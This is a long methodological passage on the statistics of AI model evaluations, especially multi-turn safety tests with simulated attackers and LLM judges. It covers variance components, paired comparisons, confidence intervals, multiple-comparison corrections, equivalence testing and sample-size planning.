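| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.90 | 4.49 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.70 | 4.29 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.26 | 3.38 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 1.74 |

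For every target, the variance between judges was at least 2.8 times the variance between repeats and at least 6 times the variance between scenarios. When scores were averaged over 50 scenarios, with one session per scenario and a single judge, the judge accounted for at least 96% of the remaining variance.

Zhu and colleagues analysed each target separately, so their judge component combines a judge's general strictness with its tendency to favour particular targets. The table has enough data to separate the two. On average across targets, 54% of the judge variance is strictness that applies to every target and cancels when targets are compared. The other 46% comes from judges favouring some targets over others. For example, Claude beats GPT-5.2 by 1.45 points when Claude is the judge but loses by 0.18 when Qwen is the judge.

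The leanings have a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, so the minimum detectable difference with one judge is about 1.2 points. Only three of the ten pairs of targets differ by more than that on the five-judge average, yet four of the five judges rank the targets in the same order. The formula treats leanings as random, but much of the disagreement here is about how widely each judge spreads its scores. Gemini's scores span 3 points and Qwen's less than 1. A wider spread increases every gap between targets but doesn't change their order.

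Self-preference probably contributes too. Every judge scored its own model higher than the judge's strictness and the model's average score would predict, and the excess was largest for Claude (0.80 points) and Qwen (0.65). Part of Qwen's excess could again come from its narrow range of scores as a judge, which would raise the score of a weak target, because Qwen is also the weakest target.

Only one of the five judges, Qwen, ranks a different target first from the full panel. A tester who picked one judge at random would therefore get a different leader about 20% of the time. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that adding sessions did not lower this figure.

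One remedy is to rotate the judges, so that the first judge reads the first conversation, the second reads the second, and so on. This requires no more verdicts than using a single judge throughout. In a test on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, each method used five verdicts per question. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single judge, 27% when all five judges read the same answer, and 20% when they took turns on five different answers.

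Rotating the judges recovers the average of this panel, including any mistake all five judges share. If the claim is about judges in general, a fifth of the target × judge variance would still remain.

The sessions varied surprisingly little between repeats. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the randomness averages out over ten turns. That is plausible for a score that reflects the whole session, but less so for a harm verdict, which can depend on a single reply.

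### The limit on what one judge can resolve

Anand measured the target × judge component directly, using about 350,000 judgments. In the study, 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) answered items from MT-Bench, two other public benchmarks and a set that Anand built. Nine judges each rated every answer three times on a 0–5 scale.

The study reports a generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the measured averages that reflects real differences between targets. As the number of items grows, the coefficient for a single judge approaches a ceiling:

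ceiling = V(target)/(V(target) + V(target × judge))

V stands for the variance of each component. The formula does not include the number of items, so adding more items cannot raise the ceiling.

With all nine judges, the ceiling on MT-Bench was 0.600, well below the conventional target of 0.8. Anand had included three of the judges to see how much they would matter: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge served by a different route. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798. The ceilings for the other three sets ranged from 0.829 to 0.929. The six-judge figures are more useful to a developer, who would have no reason to use a judge known to be weak. The difference also shows that a reliability figure means little unless the tester names the judges it covers.

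The scoring instructions mattered as much as the choice of judges. When Anand replaced the study's general instructions with MT-Bench's own, which include reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

The ceiling rose almost to 1 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring one. In a smaller experiment, four judges chose between each system's answer and a fixed model's answer, and the ceiling for one judge was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). The judges disagreed much more about how many points an answer deserved than about which of two answers was better. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to run every comparison in both orders.

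The coefficient depends on how different the tested models are, so a high value does not mean that a test can separate similar ones. The systems in this experiment ranged from GPT-3.5 to much newer models. Even with a ceiling of 0.986 on the coefficient, the minimum detectable difference in win rate was 10.1 percentage points with 500 items and one judge.

Pairwise judging is also better for measuring quality than harm. It shows which of two conversations is worse but not how often either target causes harm. If harm is rare, most pairs will be two harmless conversations, and the judge will choose between them on style. A safety tester could use pairwise judging as a second opinion on close cases rather than as a replacement for the harm rate.

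### The missing attacker component

None of these three studies varied the attacker. Anand's judges rated quality, Messing's safety data consist of single replies, and the analysis by Zhu and colleagues has no term for the simulated patient.

The closest thing to a full study comes from Gautam and colleagues, who varied the target, the attacker and the judge in multi-turn conversations. They used Qwen3.5 models of several sizes and left out attackers and judges less capable than the target. For each factor they report partial η², the variance due to that factor as a share of itself plus the unexplained variance. The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the attacker and 0.25 for the judge. (They need not add up to 1.)

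Half of the targets were the copies without refusals, but the target was still the largest factor among the safety-trained models alone. Its value was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the attacker and 0.69 for the judge. The relative size of these factors also depends on what the judge scores. On Petri's "concerning" dimension, the values for the attacker and judge were each at most 0.16. On its "admirable" dimension, the judge's value (0.26) was higher than the target's (0.20).

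Gautam and colleagues argue that differences between judges mostly cancel in a comparison of targets, while differences between attackers do not. As evidence for the second point, they report that the gaps between the safety-trained targets' scores almost disappeared when GPT-5 played the attacker. This is a target × attacker interaction, but their statistical model has no interaction terms, so they did not measure its size. They also did not measure how much of the judge component cancels. In the MindEval table, only about half of it does.

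Other results suggest that the interaction can be large. In the sycophancy test by Slater and colleagues, the gap between the same two targets ranged from −0.9 to 5.1 points on a 10-point scale across four attacker set-ups. Messing also reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks. The results covered 17 models under six harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The model × harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With only one harness, the minimum detectable difference would be about 9.7 points, however many tasks the test contained. The published intervals had separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped once Messing allowed for this interaction.

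A safety test also needs to sample different kinds of scenario. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares five models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of supporting software. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance, the largest share, so a model that looked relatively safe on one benchmark often did not on another. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, and it is predicted to rise only to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight kinds of software. With just five models, however, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, too wide to show whether an overall safety score is useless or quite reliable. Similarly, adding more scenarios to a test with a hundred about medication would reveal little about how a model handles scams or self-harm.

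For most published tests, nobody knows how much variation the attacker adds. Owiredu-Ashley says tests with one unexamined attacker have "unconstrained error bars on the attacker side".

### A pilot that would measure it

A tester could estimate all the components with a crossed pilot, in which every attacker runs every scenario against every target and every judge reads every conversation. A reasonable pilot might have six targets, 40 scenarios, five attackers and two runs of each combination, which makes 2,400 conversations. Five judges would produce 12,000 verdicts.

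The second repeat is essential because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, a single trial can't distinguish a real interaction from a lucky draw.

The pilot needs several attackers and judges because a spread estimated from two or three is very imprecise. With two targets and three attackers, an estimated leaning of 1.5 points would have a 95% interval from 0.8 to 9.4, even if the harm rates had no noise. With six targets and five attackers, the interval would run from 1.1 to 2.2.

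In practice the rates contain noise, which affects the attacker estimate most. Each pairing of a target and an attacker has only 80 conversations, so chance alone would move its harm rate by about 3 points if the true rate were 10%. The pilot would detect an attacker leaning of 5 or 6 points but could easily miss one of 1.5. Halving the noise would take four times as many conversations, or 9,600. Measuring the judges' leanings takes far fewer conversations, because all five judges read the same 400 for each target. The randomness in those conversations affects the judges equally and cancels when they are compared.

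A tester cannot measure a judge's reliability from one set of its verdicts alone, and also needs other judges, different wordings of the instructions, or correct labels. Louis Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a standard reliability coefficient from one judge's verdicts on a set of short answers and got 0.522. The judge was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts, but error-free verdicts on the same answers gave 0.523. The coefficient mainly reflected how the answers had been constructed.

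The judges should come from different developers. In a separate test of five open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family. Testers should also check that repeated requests produce new answers. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models initially returned stored answers for 99.8% of repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

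Analyzing harm rates in percentage points can show a target × attacker interaction even when a change of attacker affects both models' odds equally. Suppose a stronger attacker multiplies the odds of harm by 2.7 for both models. A's rate would rise from 12% to 27% and B's from 8% to 19%, so the gap would grow from 4 points to 8. A tester who also fits the statistical model to the log odds can separate this effect of the scale from a real change in which target is more vulnerable.

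Once a tester has estimated the components, the formula predicts the error of any other design, including how much a second attacker would help compared with 100 more scenarios. The pilot can be smaller than the eventual test. Messing found that a small sample led to broadly the same design choices as a study eight times larger. The estimates will need updating when the targets, attackers or judges change substantially, but one pilot could be used for several comparisons with the same tool.

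Gautam and colleagues have published their raw records, with ten runs for each combination of target, attacker and judge. Without running new conversations, anyone could add the missing interaction terms to their statistical model and get a first estimate of how much the gap between two targets depends on the attacker. The estimate would cover only eight Norwegian scenarios and one family of models.

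## When is a difference between two models more than chance?

Accounting for the grouping of conversations by scenario raised the standard error of the 4-point gap between models A and B from 1.89 to 2.81 points, so the gap was no longer significant (z = 1.42). However, that calculation treats the two models' scenarios as unrelated, even though both models were tested on the same 100 scenarios.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

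Two models can differ significantly even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the common practice of requiring non-overlapping intervals is too strict. If each model's rate has a standard error of s, the intervals separate once the gap between the rates exceeds 1.96s + 1.96s, or 3.92s. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the gap is only √2 × s, and the gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Requiring the intervals to separate is like using a p-value threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

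Requiring that the intervals not overlap is even stricter when both models are tested on the same scenarios. After allowing for the grouping, A's interval runs from 7.8% to 16.2% and B's from 4.5% to 11.5%. The gap between the models would have to reach 7.75 points for the intervals not to overlap, but a test that uses the shared scenarios needs a gap of only 3.75 points.

### A difference for each scenario

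Most recent work on the statistics of AI tests starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic. It recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. For simulated conversations, the developer first subtracts B's harm rate from A's in each scenario. If A did harm in three of its five conversations and B in one, the difference for that scenario is 40 points. The mean of the 100 differences is the gap of 4 points, exactly as before. Its standard error comes from how much the differences vary:

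standard error of the gap = standard deviation of the differences / sqrt(number of scenarios)

The subtraction removes much of the effect of scenarios that provoke harm from almost any model. Suppose the two models' true harm rates have a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios. The differences then have a standard deviation of 19.1 points, and the standard error of the gap is 19.1/√100, or 1.91 points. That gives z = 2.09 and p = 0.036, so the gap is significant again. Its 95% interval is 0.3 to 7.7 points.

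The naive calculation gave almost the same answer, but only because its two mistakes, ignoring the grouping and ignoring the shared scenarios, happen to cancel here.

Miller also gives a formula for readers who have only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores:

standard error of the gap = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

The r in this formula is the correlation between the measured rates. With five conversations per scenario, random noise reduces a true correlation of 0.8 to a measured one of about 0.55. A developer who entered 0.8 would get a standard error of 1.29 points and be far too confident in the result.

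When a test runs each scenario only once per model, the paired comparison counts the scenarios where the two models' results differ. In a typical single run of the example, three scenarios would turn harmful with both models, nine only with A and five only with B. McNemar's test uses only the 14 that differ, because scenarios with the same result for both models don't help to tell them apart. This gives z = (9 − 5)/√(9 + 5) ≈ 1.07, which is far from significant.

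Pairing results by scenario isn't enough if the 100 scenarios are really ten ideas with ten variations each. The variations on one idea will tend to favour the same model, so the developer should also allow for that grouping when calculating the standard error. Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error of one model's score on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

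Miller suggests that every comparison of two models include the difference between their scores, its paired standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Few readers can calculate these themselves, because doing so requires the results for each question. These statistics don't correct for a judge that raises more false alarms on one model than on the other.

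### How much of the noise comes from repeats?

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the uncertainty in the difference between two models into prediction noise, which comes from differences between repeats of the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

In the example, the gap has a standard error of 1.58 points from prediction noise and 1.07 points from data noise. Adding their squares and taking the square root gives a total standard error of 1.91 points, and prediction noise accounts for 69% of the variance. Running ten conversations per scenario instead of five would reduce the total standard error to 1.55 points.

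Wang illustrates the effect with models that solve about half of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. "Averaging" means taking the mean of many answers to each task.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 points | 8 points |
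| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each reduce the smallest significant gap moderately, but together they reduce it to about a third of its original size or less. Pairing removes the variation in difficulty that the two models share, and averaging removes most of the prediction noise, which pairing can't reduce.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. With one answer per question, the total variance of a paired difference is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score, where p is that model's success rate.

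That rule of thumb assumes that the intraclass correlation is 0.5 and that each question is equally hard for both models. With the correlation of 0.3 in the running example, the variance would be at least 1.4 times as large. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers and did not account for related questions. Models trained on similar data tend to solve the same problems, but developers train for safety in different ways, so two models may fail in different scenarios. Data noise could then make up most of the noise in a safety test, and extra repeats would help less.

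Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the problem. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found more prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and more data noise at 0.2, with about the same total. Miller shows why with an imaginary true-or-false test. At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model is either always right or always wrong on each question, and that variance rises to 1/4. Lowering the temperature therefore turns noise that repeated runs could average out into variance between questions, which more runs don't reduce.

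Averaging over five conversations still leaves some prediction noise in the differences between A and B. Treating the whole variance of these differences as data noise would overstate the data noise about threefold in the example, so Wang subtracts the estimated variance of the remaining prediction noise.

### These scenarios or all such scenarios?

The right standard error also depends on the claim. It includes only prediction noise if the claim is about these 100 scenarios, but must include data noise too if the claim is about all scenarios of their kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's summary, calls accuracy on a fixed set of test items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all items of that kind "generalized accuracy". It compares methods for estimating both, using results from 22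 models on three benchmarks.

The usual standard error formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy. NIST notes that it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty about which questions were chosen, when the questions are fixed. Making the intervals too narrow is more dangerous. This happens when a tester reruns the same scenarios several times and reports the spread between runs. That spread measures only prediction noise, so it can't support claims about other scenarios.

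For the 4-point gap, the choice matters more when the two models have different weaknesses:

| Correlation between the models' true scenario rates | Standard error, these 100 scenarios | p-value | Standard error, all such scenarios | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 0.012 | 1.91 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.012 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.58 | 0.012 | 2.81 | 0.15 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the developer could say that B did better than A on this test, but not that it would do better on another test of the same kind.

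The wider claim also assumes that the scenarios resemble random draws from a larger collection. If staff wrote them by hand, nobody can define that collection precisely. If a language model generated them from one instruction, the collection is everything the model might write from that instruction, which may be narrower than the developer intends.

### Small samples and rates near zero

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how many draws are enough by simulating tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also missed the true rate too often.

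The 92.5% figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The interval contains the true rate less often at the low rates common in safety tests. If the true harm rate is 2%, 13% of tests with 100 independent conversations will find no harm. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes 2%. So the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate at most 87% of the time.

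The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. For a measured rate p from n conversations, with z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If two of 100 conversations are harmful, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and the Wilson interval from 0.6% to 7.0%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, calculated by adding up binomial probabilities, runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Its coverage is always at least 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

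Both formulas assume independent conversations. Applied to 500 conversations in 100 groups of five, they would give intervals that are too narrow for a claim about scenarios in general. For grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method that models the groups reached its stated coverage at every sample size. They generated the data from the same assumptions the method uses, which favoured it. But when they simulated data from different assumptions, it generally still did at least as well as the usual formula.

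Two other methods don't need a bell curve for the individual scores, provided that the developer keeps each scenario whole. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, packages both in a free software library:

- **Bootstrap.** The software draws 100 scenarios at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and takes every conversation that both models had in each. It calculates the gap, does the same thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.
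- **Sign-flip permutation test.** If the models were equally safe in every scenario, each scenario's difference would be as likely to favour A as B. The software flips the sign of each difference at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the real one.

A permutation test can't show a significant difference between two models with very few scenarios. Five scenarios allow 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if A did worse in all five and the developer ran a thousand conversations in each.

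The bootstrap's failures are harder to notice. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how often its 95% intervals contained a single model's true score, using mathematics problems that come in groups, each built from one template. With 100 problems from ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95%. On programming tasks drawn from two software projects, resampling whole projects gave 53%. With one project it gave 0%, because every resample was identical.

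Qiu got much closer to 95% coverage by estimating the intraclass correlation from earlier results and widening the interval accordingly. A safety tester with only ten distinct scenarios could do the same with data from a previous test, if the old and new scenarios are similar enough.

### Statistical models and what they assume

The methods so far reduce each scenario to one number. A mixed model works with the individual conversations instead. In its simplest form it is

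log odds of harm = target's effect + scenario's effect

A random-effects model treats the scenario effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Keller and colleagues found that statistical models of this kind gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, especially about the shape of the curve.

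Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In NIST's example, AI models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On one task, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, their scores varied less between questions, but they were less consistent on each one. A safety tester could use the same breakdown to distinguish a model that always fails in a few scenarios from one that occasionally fails in many.

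*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies mixed models to safety benchmarks, with one random effect per prompt to account for repeated answers. When two targets are compared, a mixed model of this form assumes that the difference between them, in log odds, is the same in every scenario. If A is weak on medication and B on scams, that assumption is false, and the standard error will be too small for a claim about all such scenarios. In the running example, it would be close to 1.58 points instead of 1.91. Adding a term that lets the difference vary between scenarios fixes this, but the term takes more data to estimate.

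*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses hierarchical Bayesian models. The tester states in advance how plausible different values are (the prior), and the software combines this with the data to give a probability distribution for each quantity being estimated. Results can be grouped at several levels, such as repeats within scenarios and scenarios within topics.

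These statistical models use partial pooling, which pulls each scenario's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the scenario has less data. If A did harm in two of five conversations from one scenario, its measured rate there is 40%. Given A's average of 12% and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, a better estimate for that scenario is 31%, because some of the excess is probably due to chance.

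Luettgau and colleagues recommend their method even for fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Its estimates will be stable with so little data, but much of that stability comes from the prior. In one of their worked examples, the prior makes it likely that two models' overall log odds differ by less than 0.2. Harm rates of 12% and 8% differ by 0.45 in log odds, so with little data that prior would shrink the gap heavily. A developer who uses this method on a small test should publish the prior and show how the result changes under a different one.

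They call two models different only when the models' separate intervals do not overlap, which is the overly strict test described above. Their fitted statistical model allows a better comparison. It can directly give the distribution of the difference between the two models and the probability that model A is more harmful than model B, which a p-value does not give.

### Many comparisons

Anthropic's first published Petri comparison covered 14 models, which make 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally safe and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, about 4.6 pairs would appear significantly different by chance. These false alarms tend to occur together, because one model with a lucky score will appear better than several others. This clustering lowers the chance of getting at least one false alarm, but that chance is still about 79%. Petri's judge scores 38 dimensions, and testing every pair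 on every dimension would give about 173 false alarms.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 91 pairs the threshold becomes 0.00055, which requires z = 3.46. Holm's method also limits the chance of making any false claim to 5%, but it is less strict. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, a slightly weaker one to the next, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false claims among the claims made, which suits a broad search for differences that someone will check later.

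Chandrahas applied Holm's method to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Tested alone with the simple formula, each of the three would have been significant, with p-values between 0.017 and 0.029. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not run a paired test, which compares models question by question and might well have confirmed some of these gaps.

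Pairing often leaves enough statistical power to detect differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of about 160 accounting tasks, also compares nine models, using paired differences and the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Of the 36 gaps between models, 34 remained significant after correction. The two exceptions were between models next to each other in the ranking, 1.2 and 1.9 points apart. Three other gaps between neighbouring models, of 3.7 or 3.8 points, were narrowly significant.

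The size of the correction for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons are included. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends declaring these before seeing any p-values, for example every pair or only neighbours in the ranking. In its data, correcting for 40 pairs raised the required z from 1.96 to 3.23 and multiplied the number of questions needed by 2.1. A p-value of 0.036 needs no correction if the developer planned from the start to compare only A and B, but it is very weak evidence of a real difference if A and B were the most striking of 91 pairs.

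Partial pooling in a hierarchical model reduces false alarms by pulling extreme scores towards the average. How much it reduces them depends on the prior and on how well the data show the true spread between the AI models. Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical models need no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything at once, but simultaneous estimation alone does not prevent false alarms. Partial pooling is a reasonable alternative to Holm's method when a test covers many AI models, although it does not guarantee a limit on the chance of any false alarm, as Holm's method does.

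### "No significant difference" is not "equally safe"

Suppose the developer updates model B and the measured harm rate rises from 8% to 8.5%, with the same standard error of 1.91 points for the difference. The rise is far from significant, but no two models will differ significantly in a small enough test. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.2 to 4.2 points, so the update could have raised the harm rate by half.

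To show that two models are equally safe, the developer has to presume that they differ until the data show otherwise. The developer first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out a difference above the margin in each direction. This procedure is known as two one-sided tests, or TOST. At the 5% level, it gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

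With a margin of 2 points, the developer's test could never succeed. Its 90% interval extends 3.1 points either side of the measured gap, so it would exceed the margin even if that gap were zero. The test could succeed only if the standard error were below 1.22 points.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that statistical significance and equivalence are separate questions. Its equivalence margin, registered in advance, was 2 points. Wrapping models in ReAct, a common kind of agent software, lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average. That difference was both statistically significant and small enough to count as equivalent, so there is probably an effect, but a small one. In another comparison, on factual questions, changing from multiple choice to open-ended answers made a difference of 1.0 point. That difference was neither significant nor demonstrably equivalent, so it is unclear whether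 there is an effect or how small it is.

Developers often claim equivalence without such a test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a copy that needs less memory, performed about as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance or the question-by-question results a reader would need to check it. These claims were about ability, but a developer who writes that an update is "as safe as" its predecessor is also claiming equivalence.

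Pairing helps here too, because the sample needed depends on how often the two models disagree. Singh found a typical disagreement rate of 14% on MMLU, which is also the rate in the single-run version of the running example. At that rate, Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points takes 2,164 questions with pairing and 7,727 without. The paired figure is too low for the stated 80% power, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. With 2,164 questions and no true difference, they both succeed only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions.

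A developer who only needs to show that an update is no worse can run one of the two tests. For the updated model B, the upper end of the 90% interval is 3.6 points, so the data rule out a larger increase but not a smaller one. Statistics cannot settle whether a 3.6-point increase is tolerable, and the answer should not depend on the test result. With a base rate of 8%, even a 2-point margin would allow harm to rise by a quarter.

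Luettgau and colleagues instead call two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A developer should avoid this rule, because an interval is also wide when there is little data. If the developer had run only ten conversations with A and found one harmful, A's Wilson interval would run from 2% to 40%. B's interval of about 6% to 11% fits inside it, so a developer following the rule would call the models equally safe just because it had barely tested A.

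Two models can also behave differently even when their overall rates are equal. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems, and their average scores differed by 0.6 points. Yet 9.1% of answers were right with the first method and wrong with the second, and 8.5% were the other way round. In a safety test, an update that fixed ten scenarios about self-harm and broke ten about fraud would leave the harm rate unchanged and pass an equivalence test. A developer can find such shifts by comparing results scenario by scenario, but needs enough repeats of each scenario to tell them from chance.

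## How many conversations are needed?

The developer ran too few conversations to detect a 4-point gap reliably. If the true harm rates are 12% and 8%, the paired comparison with 100 scenarios and five repeats has a standard error of 1.91 points. The expected z-score is then 2.09, barely above the threshold of 1.96, so the test has only about a 55% chance of detecting the gap. A developer can calculate this chance, called the test's power, before running any conversations.

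### The sample-size formula

A gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap in a bell curve, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap therefore has to equal 2.80 standard errors. For n independent conversations with each model, this gives

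n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / gap²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For 12% against 8%, n is 7.85 × 0.1792/0.0016, or about 880 conversations per model. A power of 90% would take about 1,180.

Conversations that share a scenario provide less information about scenarios in general than the same number of conversations from different scenarios. With five conversations per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, which raises the requirement to about 1,930 conversations per model if each model gets its own scenarios.

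Running both models on the same scenarios reduces it again. Miller gives a formula for the number of scenarios k in a paired comparison with m repeats:

k = 7.85 × (between + within/m) / gap²

"Between" is the variance across scenarios in the true difference between the two models, and "within" is the variance among repeats of the same scenario, summed over both models. In the running example, they are 0.0114 and 0.125. The table shows how many scenarios are needed for 80% power when the two rates average 10% and the correlations match the running example.

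| True gap | Independent conversations per model, unpaired | Paired scenarios, 1 conversation per model | Paired scenarios, 5 per model | Paired scenarios, 20 per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (15% and 5%) | 140 | 110 | 32 | 17 |
| 4 points (12% and 8%) | 880 | 670 | 180 | 87 |
| 2 points (11% and 9%) | 3,530 | 2,680 | 710 | 340 |
| 1 point (10.5% and 9.5%) | 14,100 | 10,700 | 2,830 | 1,350 |

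Halving the gap a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of conversations it needs. To detect a 1-point gap with five repeats per scenario, a developer needs more than 14,000 conversations with each model. The smallest entries in the table are too low, because the bell curve is a poor approximation with 17 scenarios. Harms much rarer than those in the table need a different calculation.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that a test of a given size can detect. With 100 scenarios and five repeats, the developer can detect a gap as small as 2.80 × 1.91, or 5.4 points, with 80% power. Correcting for many comparisons increases the number of scenarios needed. Comparing all 91 pairs of 14 models with Bonferroni's threshold of z = 3.46 takes about 2.4 times as many scenarios as comparing one pair.

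The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would change the developer's decision. If a 2-point gap would affect which model to release, a test sized to detect a 4-point gap has too few conversations, even if an earlier run happened to show a gap of 4 points.

### More repeats or more scenarios?

In the 4-point row of the table, a test needs 670 conversations per model with one conversation per scenario, 900 with five and 1,740 with twenty. But scenarios cost money too, since somebody has to write them and check that they make sense.

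Suppose a scenario costs s, and a repeat costs c, where a repeat means one conversation with each model and the judge's verdicts on both. The whole test costs k(s + mc), and the variance of the gap is (between + within/m)/k. Multiplying the two cancels k and gives the price of a fixed amount of precision:

between × s + within × c + m × between × c + within × s/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

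m* = sqrt(s × within / (c × between))

If a scenario costs ten times as much as a repeat, m* is about 10 in the running example. The exact number matters little. For the same power, five repeats per scenario would cost 14% more and twenty would cost 11% more, but only one would cost about three times as much.

If a scenario costs the same as a repeat, m* falls to about 3. If a language model can write good scenarios for almost nothing, the developer should run each one once, provided they are not near-copies. m* also falls if the two models have different weaknesses, because "between" is then larger. If their scenario rates are uncorrelated, m* is about 5 rather than 10.

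Two studies seem to disagree about whether repeating questions is worthwhile. Messing found that, for a fixed number of model calls on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using new questions first and then varying the wording of the prompt. Wang found that averaging repeated answers can make a test several times more sensitive. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of questions added only about a sixth as much noise as the variation between answers to the same question. Wang calculated that averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

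Messing estimated one model's score, while Wang estimated the gap between two models on the same questions. Most of the uncertainty in a single score comes from some questions being harder than others, which repeats cannot reduce. Most of that variation in difficulty cancels in the gap, leaving mainly the noise between repeats, which more repeats reduce. Likewise, in the running example, using ten conversations per scenario instead of one reduces the standard error of model A's harm rate by 39% and that of the gap by 58%.

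Messing also assumed that the calls could be spent on new questions at no extra cost, while Wang took the list of questions as given. Even in a paired comparison, 500 scenarios run once would give a standard error of 1.65 points, lower than the 1.91 points from 100 scenarios run five times. Repeats are a good use of money when scenarios are expensive or the list is fixed, and when the goal is a comparison.

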